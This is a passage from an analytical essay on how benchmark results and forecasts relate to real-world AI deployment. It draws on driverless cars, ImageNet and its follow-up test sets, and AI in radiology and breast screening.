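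Limiting the service area makes the reliability problem smaller, because a car that never leaves Phoenix does not have to drive through a blizzard. A launch in one city is therefore weak evidence of when the service will reach another with different roads or weather.

### Forecasts and bets

Two months after the Urban Challenge, General Motors, which had sponsored the winning car, announced that it would test driverless technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018. CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?* reported the forecast and GM executives' view that the main obstacles might be human rather than technical. According to Engadget's *GM plans to have driverless cars on the road by 2018*, GM planned to start modestly, with a car that would drive itself on highways and leave local streets to its owner.

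In the same CBS News report, Stanford's Sebastian Thrun called the goal technically attainable but was not confident that such cars would reach showrooms within a decade, because of "very fundamental, basic regulations" in many countries. He was right to doubt the date, since the hands-free highway driving system GM was selling by 2018 still required the driver to watch the road.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was more optimistic. When California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars in September 2012, Brin predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012). For taxis, this came true two years early. Jackson (2012), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Made Legal In California*, reported that Brin also hoped at the event to see the cars on public streets in five years or less. If he meant cars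 that the public could use without a driver, his estimate was at least three years too early.

Chris Urmson led the technical work on Boss, the 2007 winner, before running Google's project. In October 2015, he indicated that people would be able to buy a self-driving car in about four years. He had a 12-year-old son and said, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license". Levin (2015), in *Google’s self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, thought Google was well ahead of the car industry, where most executives expected to wait a decade or more. GM, which was behind its 2008 plan, told investors that same week that it hoped to demonstrate an autonomous Chevrolet a year later. Four years after Urmson's forecast, Waymo's paying customers in Phoenix still generally had a trained driver in the car. The car executives were too pessimistic about driverless taxis, which arrived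 in five years, but they were closer than Urmson on cars for sale.

Urmson's later forecasts were better, mainly because they were narrower. After leaving Google to run the self-driving company Aurora, he expected services "in certain communities" within five years, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?* In a June 2019 interview with Slate, reported in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* (2019), he predicted a few hundred or a few thousand self-driving vehicles within five years, self-driving cars in a handful of cities in five to ten, and self-driving cars everywhere in 30 to 50. The first two predictions have held up well, but it will be decades before the third can be judged.

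Other executives made worse predictions. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) reviewed a set of arrival dates that industry leaders had given by March 2017. Every date that had already passed was wrong.

The most instructive forecast was a $500 bet that the journalist Timothy B. Lee made in November 2010 against his colleague Ryan Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. She would turn 16 in 2026. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) set out the terms. For Avent to win, someone without a licence would have to be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington on her 16th birthday, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. The car had to be commercially available, to buy or as a taxi, with nobody guiding it on board or remotely.

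Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, as he reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). But he had been too pessimistic about the technology. He had doubted that self-driving cars would be available to consumers before the 2030s, and by the time he won, people had been hailing driverless taxis for more than five years. He won on the bet's terms. Waymo did not serve Washington, Philadelphia or the motorway between them, and its use of remote staff might have broken the rule against outside help. One of Lee's readers had predicted in 2010 that the choice of route could decide the bet.

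In a similar wager that is still open, the programmer John Carmack has bet Jeff Atwood $10,000, for charity, that fully autonomous cars will be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. The terms, in codinghorror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, require a car that can drive in all conditions except a natural disaster or emergency. Carmack could still lose if Waymo expanded to a hundred mapped cities but its cars could not drive in all those conditions.

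### How the cars compare with human drivers

By June 2026 Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles, just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million. But that minimum applies to a single unchanging system with no deaths, driven on all kinds of American roads, whereas Waymo has changed its software repeatedly and driven mostly on city streets. Its record is therefore not enough to determine how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

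Waymo's cars have driven far enough to show a good deal about serious injuries. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates are involved in 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. By the rule of three, 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate, and Waymo has driven 19 times as far. The company reports 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less common, and those injuring pedestrians were 93% less common. The smallest reduction was 48%, for front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

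These are Waymo's own calculations, but they use crash reports that US law requires, and other researchers can download the data. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, which matters because the human rate of serious crashes in San Francisco is about four times that in Phoenix. Some gaps in the data probably make human drivers look safer than they are, since many of their crashes are never reported to police.

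The evidence is limited mostly by where the cars drove. The figures for human drivers leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. Still, there is now strong evidence that these cars are safer than the average human driver on ordinary city streets in mild weather.

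Apollo Go has offered much less evidence of its safety. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November 2026 that its safety record was about ten times better than human drivers', according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). He may be right, but the report gives no crash figures to check the claim against.

Almost all of this evidence arrived after the launch. In 2020 Waymo could not have proved from driverless miles alone that its cars were safer than human drivers. It relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument that combines test results with an analysis of what could go wrong, and later checks that argument against the crash record.

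### Why it took thirteen years

Thrun and GM both cited regulation as an obstacle in 2008. Lee made the argument in more detail, predicting that lawmakers would not seriously consider the subject until prototypes were about as safe as people, and would then delay for years. Lawmakers moved sooner than that, and Nevada, Florida and California all passed laws within two years of his post. California's law required a licensed driver behind the wheel, International Business Times reported, but a company ready to remove the driver could have gone elsewhere. Waymo eventually removed the driver in Arizona, which had few rules against it.

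The better explanation for the first thirteen years is that the cars were not reliable enough. Google had ample money and permission to test on public roads, yet it kept trained drivers in its cars for most of the decade. This explanation is hard to separate from fear of lawsuits. Lee argued that juries would punish a rich manufacturer far more heavily than an ordinary motorist, so the cars would have to be much safer than human drivers before any company took the risk. If he was right, liability raised the standard of reliability that engineers had to meet.

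Brooks thinks self-driving cars could have arrived much sooner if sensors and other equipment had been built into the roads, but developers insisted on putting everything in the car. Lee had argued in 2010 that equipping the roads would help little, because the hard part was coping when things went wrong, including when road markings were missing or sensors gave bad readings. Waymo's success shows that special roads were not necessary, but they might still have been faster.

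Cost did little to delay the first driverless ride, because Google was willing to pay for years of work that earned almost nothing. It has more effect on how widely the service spreads. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing new areas. Empty cars still wear out and need remote help at the same rate per mile as full ones.

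Mapping one city at a time must also have slowed the spread, but it no longer looks like the main constraint. Waymo began service in three cities at once in September 2026. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Regulation has become more important now that the cars work. California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties in August 2026, while New York dropped a plan to legalise robotaxis the same year. Search Engine, a podcast that covered the dispute over robotaxis in Boston, found unions and politicians in several Democratic-leaning cities trying to ban them. A better safety record may not change their minds, because part of the opposition is about drivers' jobs.

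## Fixed test sets: what ImageNet scores measured

In 2007 each driverless car had one run on one day. The ImageNet challenge tested each program on 100,000 photographs, enough to measure its error rate on that kind of photograph to within about half a percentage point, so luck had almost no effect on who won. It was much less clear whether a program would do as well on photographs from elsewhere, or whether naming the contents of a photograph resembled any job people needed done.

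### How the challenge worked

Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the challenge, wanted to have photographs labelled automatically so that people could search them. They drew the 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures organised around WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. To find pictures for a category, they typed its name and synonyms into several image search engines. For example, they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They repeated the searches in languages such as Chinese and Spanish.

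Many of the results were irrelevant, so the organisers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture matched its category. A few votes were enough for a cat, but a Burmese cat needed more because workers disagreed more often. When the organisers checked 1,500 test pictures by hand, they found only five labelling mistakes.

From 2012, teams trained their programs on about 1.3 million pictures, measured their progress on another 50,000, and then used them to label the 100,000 test pictures. The categories were an odd mixture that included "velvet", "restaurant" and, to test fine distinctions, 120 breeds of dog.

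A picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. To avoid punishing a program for naming the wrong fruit, the organisers allowed five guesses per picture and accepted the answer if any of them matched the label. The main score was the share of pictures on which all five guesses failed:

top-5 error = pictures with no matching guess ÷ all test pictures

A stricter measure, top-1 accuracy, counts only the program's first choice. The best network of 2018 was right about 96% of the time with five guesses but only 83% of the time with one.

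### The jump of 2012

The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, reached 16.4%, while the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, reached 26.2%. The runner-up was no better than the previous year's winner, so nearly all of that year's progress came from one team's change of method. Most entrants in 2013 adopted the same type of neural network, and almost all used it by 2014, when the winning error was 6.7%.

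In February 2015 a Microsoft team announced an error of 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) called this the first result to beat the reported human error of 5.1%. The winning error in the contest fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), after which the organisers retired the classification task.

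### One person and 1,500 photographs

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one annotator, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures at about one a minute. For each picture, the annotator chose up to five categories from a list of 1,000, with 13 example photographs beside each category. A second annotator practised on 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

The first annotator labeled 1,500 pictures, so the annotator's true error rate could easily have been from about 4% to 6%. The Microsoft result was 0.16 percentage points lower than the annotator's measured error, a difference of two or three pictures in 1,500. The Microsoft team also combined the answers of six networks. Its best single network had an error of 5.71%, which was worse than the annotator's.

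The choice of human baseline changes the date of the milestone by years. The 2013 winner, with an error of 11.7%, slightly outperformed the second annotator. Korzekwa, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, estimates that AI took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from beginner to superhuman performance. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a more careful comparison, with five trained people and labels that allowed several correct answers per picture. They found that only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects rather than living things, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model.

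People and programs also failed for different reasons. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the first annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24% to not realising that the right category was on the list. The 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, seldom had trouble with dog breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem. The annotator made no errors of that kind. A program could therefore make fewer errors than a person overall by distinguishing breeds better, while still missing small objects that people easily recognise.

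The title of Kaiming He and colleagues' paper includes the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", but they wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. Their system still got 38% of the "spotlight" pictures wrong.

### What the photographs left out

ImageNet was a static test, and it left out at least four things that matter in real use.

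A person had framed every picture in ImageNet and thought it worth putting online. In the average category, the object filled 36% of the picture. A household robot has no photographer to frame what its camera sees, so it may see a chair from below, half hidden by a curtain. The robot can move to get a better view, but ImageNet didn't test that either.

Second, only one label per image counted as correct. The top-5 rule made this fairer, but it also let a program make four wrong guesses for every right one without penalty. A photo app that gave every picture one right label and four wrong ones would annoy its users.

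The errors also had no consequences, and all counted equally. The organisers tried a score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. It ranked the entrants in the same order as top-5 error, so they dropped it. That was reasonable for choosing a winner, but someone deciding whether to use a program needs to know which mistakes it makes as well as how many.

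Finally, the test set stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, and researchers kept using the challenge's validation pictures for years afterwards. Most of the photographs date from the late 2000s, and mobile phones and cars look different now.

Researchers have tested how much some of these omissions matter, first by changing the test set as little as possible and then by using images less like the original photographs.

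### New photographs of the same kind

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to rebuild the test set from scratch. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, one of the original sources, at around the same time as the originals. They gave Mechanical Turk workers almost the same instructions as before. For each category they chose ten new pictures that workers had recognised about as often as the old ones, 10,000 in all, and removed any with the wrong label.

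Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most networks. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

An obvious suspicion is that developers had spent years tuning their programs to the old pictures. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. They actually lost slightly less. Across the networks, the two accuracies closely followed a straight line:

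new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 20.2 lowers every network's score. The 1.11 means a network one point ahead on the old pictures was, on average, slightly more than one point ahead on the new ones, so the order of the networks hardly changed.

The researchers think the new pictures were slightly harder, and they showed how easily that can happen by building two more test sets from the same pool, using pictures that workers had recognised more readily. Average accuracy fell by only 3 points on pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked out, and rose by 2 on the most recognisable pictures. Every picture in all three sets had a correct label, but the choice of set changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best network and the weakest of AlexNet's successors.

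### Choosing a program and planning for its mistakes

Suppose a picture agency wants to label 10,000 photographs a day and is choosing between two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. On the original ImageNet pictures, VGG-19 has a top-1 accuracy of 74.2% and ResNet-152 has 78.3%. The agency picks ResNet-152 and hires enough staff to correct the 2,170 mistakes a day expected at that accuracy.

If the agency's photographs are like the ones Recht and colleagues collected, ResNet-152 gets 67.0% of them right and makes 3,300 mistakes a day, about 50% more than the agency planned for. VGG-19 would have made 3,810, so the agency was right to choose ResNet-152, but it hired too few people to handle the mistakes.

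| | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Saved by choosing ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes a day, judging by the old pictures | 2,580 | 2,170 | 410 |
| Mistakes a day on the new pictures | 3,810 | 3,300 | 510 |

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark score. A score used as a compass only has to show which system is better, while one used as a certificate has to establish that a system is good enough to rely on. Koyejo thinks many arguments about benchmarks make no progress because one side defends scores as a compass while the other attacks them as a certificate. He also warns that scores can fail as a compass, for example when some developers train for the test more than others.

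Forecasting when a capability will reach real use usually requires a reasonable estimate of its error rate in that use. The agency could use ImageNet scores to choose a network without knowing its true error rate, but not to work out whether automatic labelling would be cheap enough to adopt.

### Chairs on their sides

The second test changed the photographs deliberately. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue in *ObjectNet* that online photographs are a problem because people share the ones they like, which tend to show objects the usual way up in the usual places. So they paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph things at home. A phone app told each person which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, choosing at random from four rooms, 50 rotations and three viewpoints. The researchers discarded about half of the pictures, many of which were photographs of screens,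 and kept 50,000 in 313 categories, 113 of which were also in the ImageNet challenge.

On those 113 categories, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. Rotation alone changed accuracy by about 20 points between the easiest and hardest positions, and background and viewpoint each changed it by about 15. When the researchers looked only at the easier conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. Seven people correctly identified the objects in ObjectNet pictures about 95% of the time, though the researchers called that result preliminary.

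Extra training helped less than it usually does. ResNet-152 started at 29% on the shared categories, rose to 45% after training on 16 ObjectNet pictures per category, and reached only 50% with 64 per category.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many ObjectNet pictures show several things, so a network might reasonably name the wrong one. He drew a box around the right object in each of 18,574 pictures and ran networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on the whole pictures. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. He estimated that accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet, and agreed that the networks generalised poorly.

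Borji's correction fairly measures how well the networks recognise an isolated object, but in real use a system also has to draw the box. By drawing it himself, Borji restored some of the framing that a photographer normally supplies, so his results show roughly how much that framing helps.

### Six practical jobs

The networks' ranking stayed mostly the same in both of these tests, perhaps because both still involved naming everyday objects. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) examined whether the ranking also held for other work. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and retrained each one on six sets of pictures that experts had collected for a practical purpose. Four of the sets came from contests on Kaggle, a data competition website.

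Across the whole range, better ImageNet networks generally did better. But most of that gain came from replacing the oldest or smallest networks. Among networks that already scored above 70% on ImageNet, further improvement there was worth very little on most of the tasks:

| Task | Gain from 10 more points on ImageNet, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
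| Naming animals photographed by wildlife cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

Even the larger gains are uncertain, because individual networks were scattered widely around the trend. The gain for satellite images was zero because most of the networks were already more than 99% accurate and had almost no room to improve.

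That does not explain the result for eye disease, where there was still room to improve. The contest's winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the doctors. Fang and colleagues raised their scores by about 0.03 just by varying the colour and angle of the training pictures. With this and other changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

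Earlier research had found that ImageNet scores predicted performance on a dozen other data sets very well. Fang and colleagues point out that all twelve consisted of pictures from the web, as ImageNet does. They suspect that this is why the scores carried over, which is plausible, but the six data sets they tested are too few to settle it. Those six were also fixed sets of pictures with known answers, whereas in real use a farmer with a sick cassava plant has to take a usable photograph first.

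For a forecaster in the late 2010s, the first large jump on ImageNet was therefore a better signal of real use than the later ones. AlexNet's method spread to almost every kind of image task, while many of the later accuracy gains helped much less outside ImageNet.

### Photo search arrived in seven months

Searching personal photographs was one job that closely matched the test. In May 2013, seven months after the October 2012 results, Google let users of its Google+ social network search their own photographs for things like "flower" or "car" without labelling them first. Its engineers had trained networks similar to AlexNet for this, and Google had hired AlexNet's three creators that March.

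Image recognition moved quickly into photo search because the ImageNet challenge had tested nearly the whole job. The input was an ordinary photograph that someone had already framed, and the output was a label. Mistakes also did little harm. If a search for "dog" turns up a sheep, the user scrolls past it, and nobody notices the dog that the search missed. A program that was wrong about one picture in six, even with five guesses, was already useful, because an owner looking for a photograph otherwise had to scroll through thousands of them.

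Companies could also leave out whatever didn't work. Google based its categories on labels people used and dropped those its networks handled badly. Waymo similarly chooses which streets to serve, but its cars must still handle any cyclists they meet there, so leaving out hard cases is far easier for an app.

Some labelling mistakes were harmful. In June 2015 the new Google Photos app labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Top-5 error gives all mistakes equal weight, so it would have counted this one the same as confusing two kinds of terrier.

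Photo search is checked use, because the person searching looks at the results. By May 2016 Google Photos had 200 million monthly users, the figure used here for wide use. A clear case of unsupervised use began in April 2016, when Facebook started generating spoken descriptions of photographs for blind users, who could not check them by looking. Facebook limited the descriptions to about 100 things that its software recognised reliably.

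| Kind of use | Event | Date | Time after AlexNet's win (October 2012) | Time after the "human-level" result (February 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked use | Photo search on Google+ | May 2013 | 7 months | 21 months earlier |
| First unsupervised use | Facebook's descriptions for blind users | By April 2016 | 3½ years | 14 months |
| Wide use | 200 million monthly users of Google Photos | By May 2016 | 3 years 7 months | 15 months |

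The human comparison mattered little for photo search, as the last column shows. People were searching their photographs by content almost two years before any program beat the human error rate of 5.1%, so a forecaster who waited for human-level accuracy would have missed the product's arrival. For jobs where mistakes can do serious harm, such as reading medical scans, beating that rate did not show that a program was ready.

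### Image recognition in 2026

The accuracies in these studies are now out of date. Barbu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy showed no sign of closing, but it narrowed sharply within three years. In 2022 Google's CoCa, a network trained on billions of images with descriptions or labels, correctly classified about 83% of ObjectNet images in the shared categories with a single guess and no training on ObjectNet, compared with 29% for ResNet-152.

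Progress also resumed on some of the practical tasks. Fang and colleagues tested networks from the CLIP family, which OpenAI had trained on pictures and captions from the web. The best outperformed the 19 ImageNet networks on at least four of the six data sets. The improvement came with a broader source of training data, after years when better designs for ImageNet had added little.

By 2026 the leading general-purpose AI models accept photographs and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences, rather than choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 categories. A user can ask what is in a picture, what the sign in the background says, or which of two plants looks diseased. The 1,000-category test is too easy to separate these models, and developers now compare them on questions that require reasoning about charts, diagrams and documents.

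## One task within a job: from image recognition to radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three creators of AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton thought it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind AlexNet, would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

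The ten years have now passed, and the United States has about 10% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His claim about accuracy on images has held up fairly well, though the harder scans took closer to ten years than five, but his inference about jobs was wrong.

### Programs against radiologists

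In 2017 a program called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The win was narrow, because a radiologist looking at a chest X-ray also checks for broken ribs, tumours and anything else that might be wrong. Most programs in the following years looked for a single condition in a single type of scan.

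A much broader test came in September 2026, when Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, and its hospital partners published RADAR, a program that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs. RADAR and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions each judged scans from 300 patients. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that RADAR did better on average than 23 of the radiologists, and that the other three, all senior, were only slightly ahead of it. Hinton's ten-year estimate was therefore about right for abdominal CT.

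Contests like this can underrate radiologists, who don't necessarily perform the same way in a test as at work. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a mammography program that beat 61% of 101 radiologists in organised reading tests. A review it cites found that such programs outperformed radiologists in tests of that kind, but only matched them when compared against decisions made during ordinary screening. Works in Progress mentions a study of 27 mammogram readers that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy with real patients. A program that beats a panel of radiologists in a test may therefore have no advantage over the same radiologists at work.

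### From a scan to a decision

Suppose a woman of 60 is losing weight, and her doctor orders a scan of her abdomen. A radiologist first checks that it is the right scan and may change the settings. The images show a small shadow on the liver. If a scan from two years ago shows the same shadow at the same size, it is probably harmless. If the shadow is new and her notes record an operation for bowel cancer, the cancer may have spread. The radiologist writes a report recommending what to do next, discusses it with the surgeon, and may have to defend it in court if the report is wrong.

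| Step | Does a typical test set cover it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the scan and its settings | No, the scans already exist |
| Finding abnormalities in the images | Yes, for the conditions on the test's list |
| Comparing earlier images | Usually not |
| Using the patient's history and laboratory results | Usually not |
| Writing the report | Not if the test scores only a list of conditions |
| Advising other doctors and the patient | No |
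| Taking legal responsibility | No |

The steps a test leaves out can affect performance even on the step it covers. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image. A doctor who knows the patient has had surgery is unlikely to make that mistake.

Developers are working on several of the other steps. DAMO is building a system that combines scans with medical history, blood tests and treatment guidelines, but *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026) describes it as still exploratory. Other companies' programs draft the report for a radiologist to approve. As of June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any of the new drafting tools covered in *Daily News Clip* (Connecticut Hospital Association, 2026), though some radiology practices were already using them in research studies.

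The radiologist John Mongan told The Penn Gazette (*Premature Autopsy*) that the people predicting his replacement "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Hinton more or less agrees. He says in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

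### Why faster reading did not mean fewer radiologists

Finding abnormalities is one of many tasks in a radiologist's job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. That figure probably understates the share for a typical radiologist who reads scans because, as one reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out, the remaining time includes meals, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never perform.

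The number of radiologists needed also depends on how many scans doctors order. If the rest of the work grows in line with the number of scans, then

radiologists needed = V × (1 − r × s)

Here V is the number of scans compared with today, r is the share of working time spent reading them, and s is the share of reading time that AI saves. In tests, RADAR cut reading time by 30.7%. If r is 36%, that saving would reduce the number of radiologists needed by 11%, and a 12% rise in scans would cancel that reduction. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that US radiologists' caseload rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

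If AI did all the reading, scans would have to increase by 56% to keep the same number of radiologists busy. The number of scans per insured American rose by slightly more than that, 60%, between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with faster digital systems. However, the required increase depends heavily on r. If reading takes up 70% of the job, scans would have to more than triple.

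Hinton now gives this growth in demand as the first reason his forecast failed. An ageing population and wider insurance cover also contributed. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned $571,000 on average that year. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, while radiologists carry on with the rest of their work. Pay and vacancies can both rise while software takes over more of the reading, so neither is evidence against that forecast.

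### Many approved devices, few that work alone

By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Companies have built many products, but authorisation does not show that they help patients. The FDA cleared 1,376 of the devices by a route that requires a maker to show only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) examined the paperwork for 717 radiology devices and found that only 8% of the makers had tested their device with a person using it, although most of these devices are meant for use by a person. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found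 a test of patient outcomes for only three of 1,357 devices.

In nearly all of this use, a person checks the AI's output. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, seven years after CheXNet.

The FDA allows only a few devices to work without a doctor reading the image. One is IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It can be used only for adults with no previous diagnosis of the disease, and the clinic must supply two sharp photographs of the back of the eye. If glare or a small pupil spoils a photograph, the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

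Rejecting bad photographs is safe, but it can make a system much less useful. In a 2020 field study, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed nurses in Thai clinics using the company's eye-screening program. The program had matched specialists in laboratory tests and could give a result in minutes, where patients had sometimes waited weeks. But many clinics couldn't darken the room enough to take a good photograph, and the program rejected about a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because each photograph had to be uploaded. The program's laboratory accuracy did not apply to patients whose photographs it rejected, and this was the problem, rather than errors in reading the photographs it accepted.

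Europe has gone further than the United States in letting software work alone. In 2022, five years after CheXNet, the software ChestLink received EU clearance to read chest X-rays without a radiologist (The Verge Today, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara gained similar permission for normal mammograms in 32 countries in September 2026. These are dates of permission, and unsupervised use may have started later.

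### Breast screening: a false start and a success

Breast screening had already adopted one generation of software that did not work. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists found more cancers when a program marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). The FDA approved the technology in 1998. In 2001 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began paying radiologists an extra $7 per mammogram for using it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms.

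The benefit did not carry over to ordinary clinics. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. One reason may be that radiologists relaxed when the computer marked nothing. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% on the same films without it. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software's use in 2018.

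The newer software has much better evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that routine or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% went to one radiologist, and the riskier ones went to two. That works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of about 45%, which is close to the 44.3% cut in reading workload in the interim results from the first 80,033 women.

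The trial measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
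| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase.

The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. It amounts to about 11 fewer cases in a group of 53,000 women, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main purpose was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

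Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found more than two years later without AI, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused problems, so treating them would do harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

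Even so, this is the strongest success in medical imaging so far. AI took over almost half of the reading, and screening improved on the trial's main measures. Screening with AI also found more cancers in real-world use in Germany. Among 463,094 women, it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, though the comparison was not randomized.

Breast screening suits AI partly because the job is unusually similar to an image-recognition test. Radiologists look at one type of image for one disease, and most of the women are healthy. In the Swedish programme, at least one radiologist also read every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI alongside a radiologist but did not test whether the software could work alone.

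### Accuracy or rules?

People who follow the field disagree about why software still reads so few scans by itself. One explanation is that it isn't accurate enough outside the places where its developers tested it. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use different equipment or record diagnoses differently. Developers also tend to leave blurred images and doubtful diagnoses out of their training data, so the programs learn mostly from easy cases. ImageNet programs had a similar weakness with photographs of objects in unusual positions.

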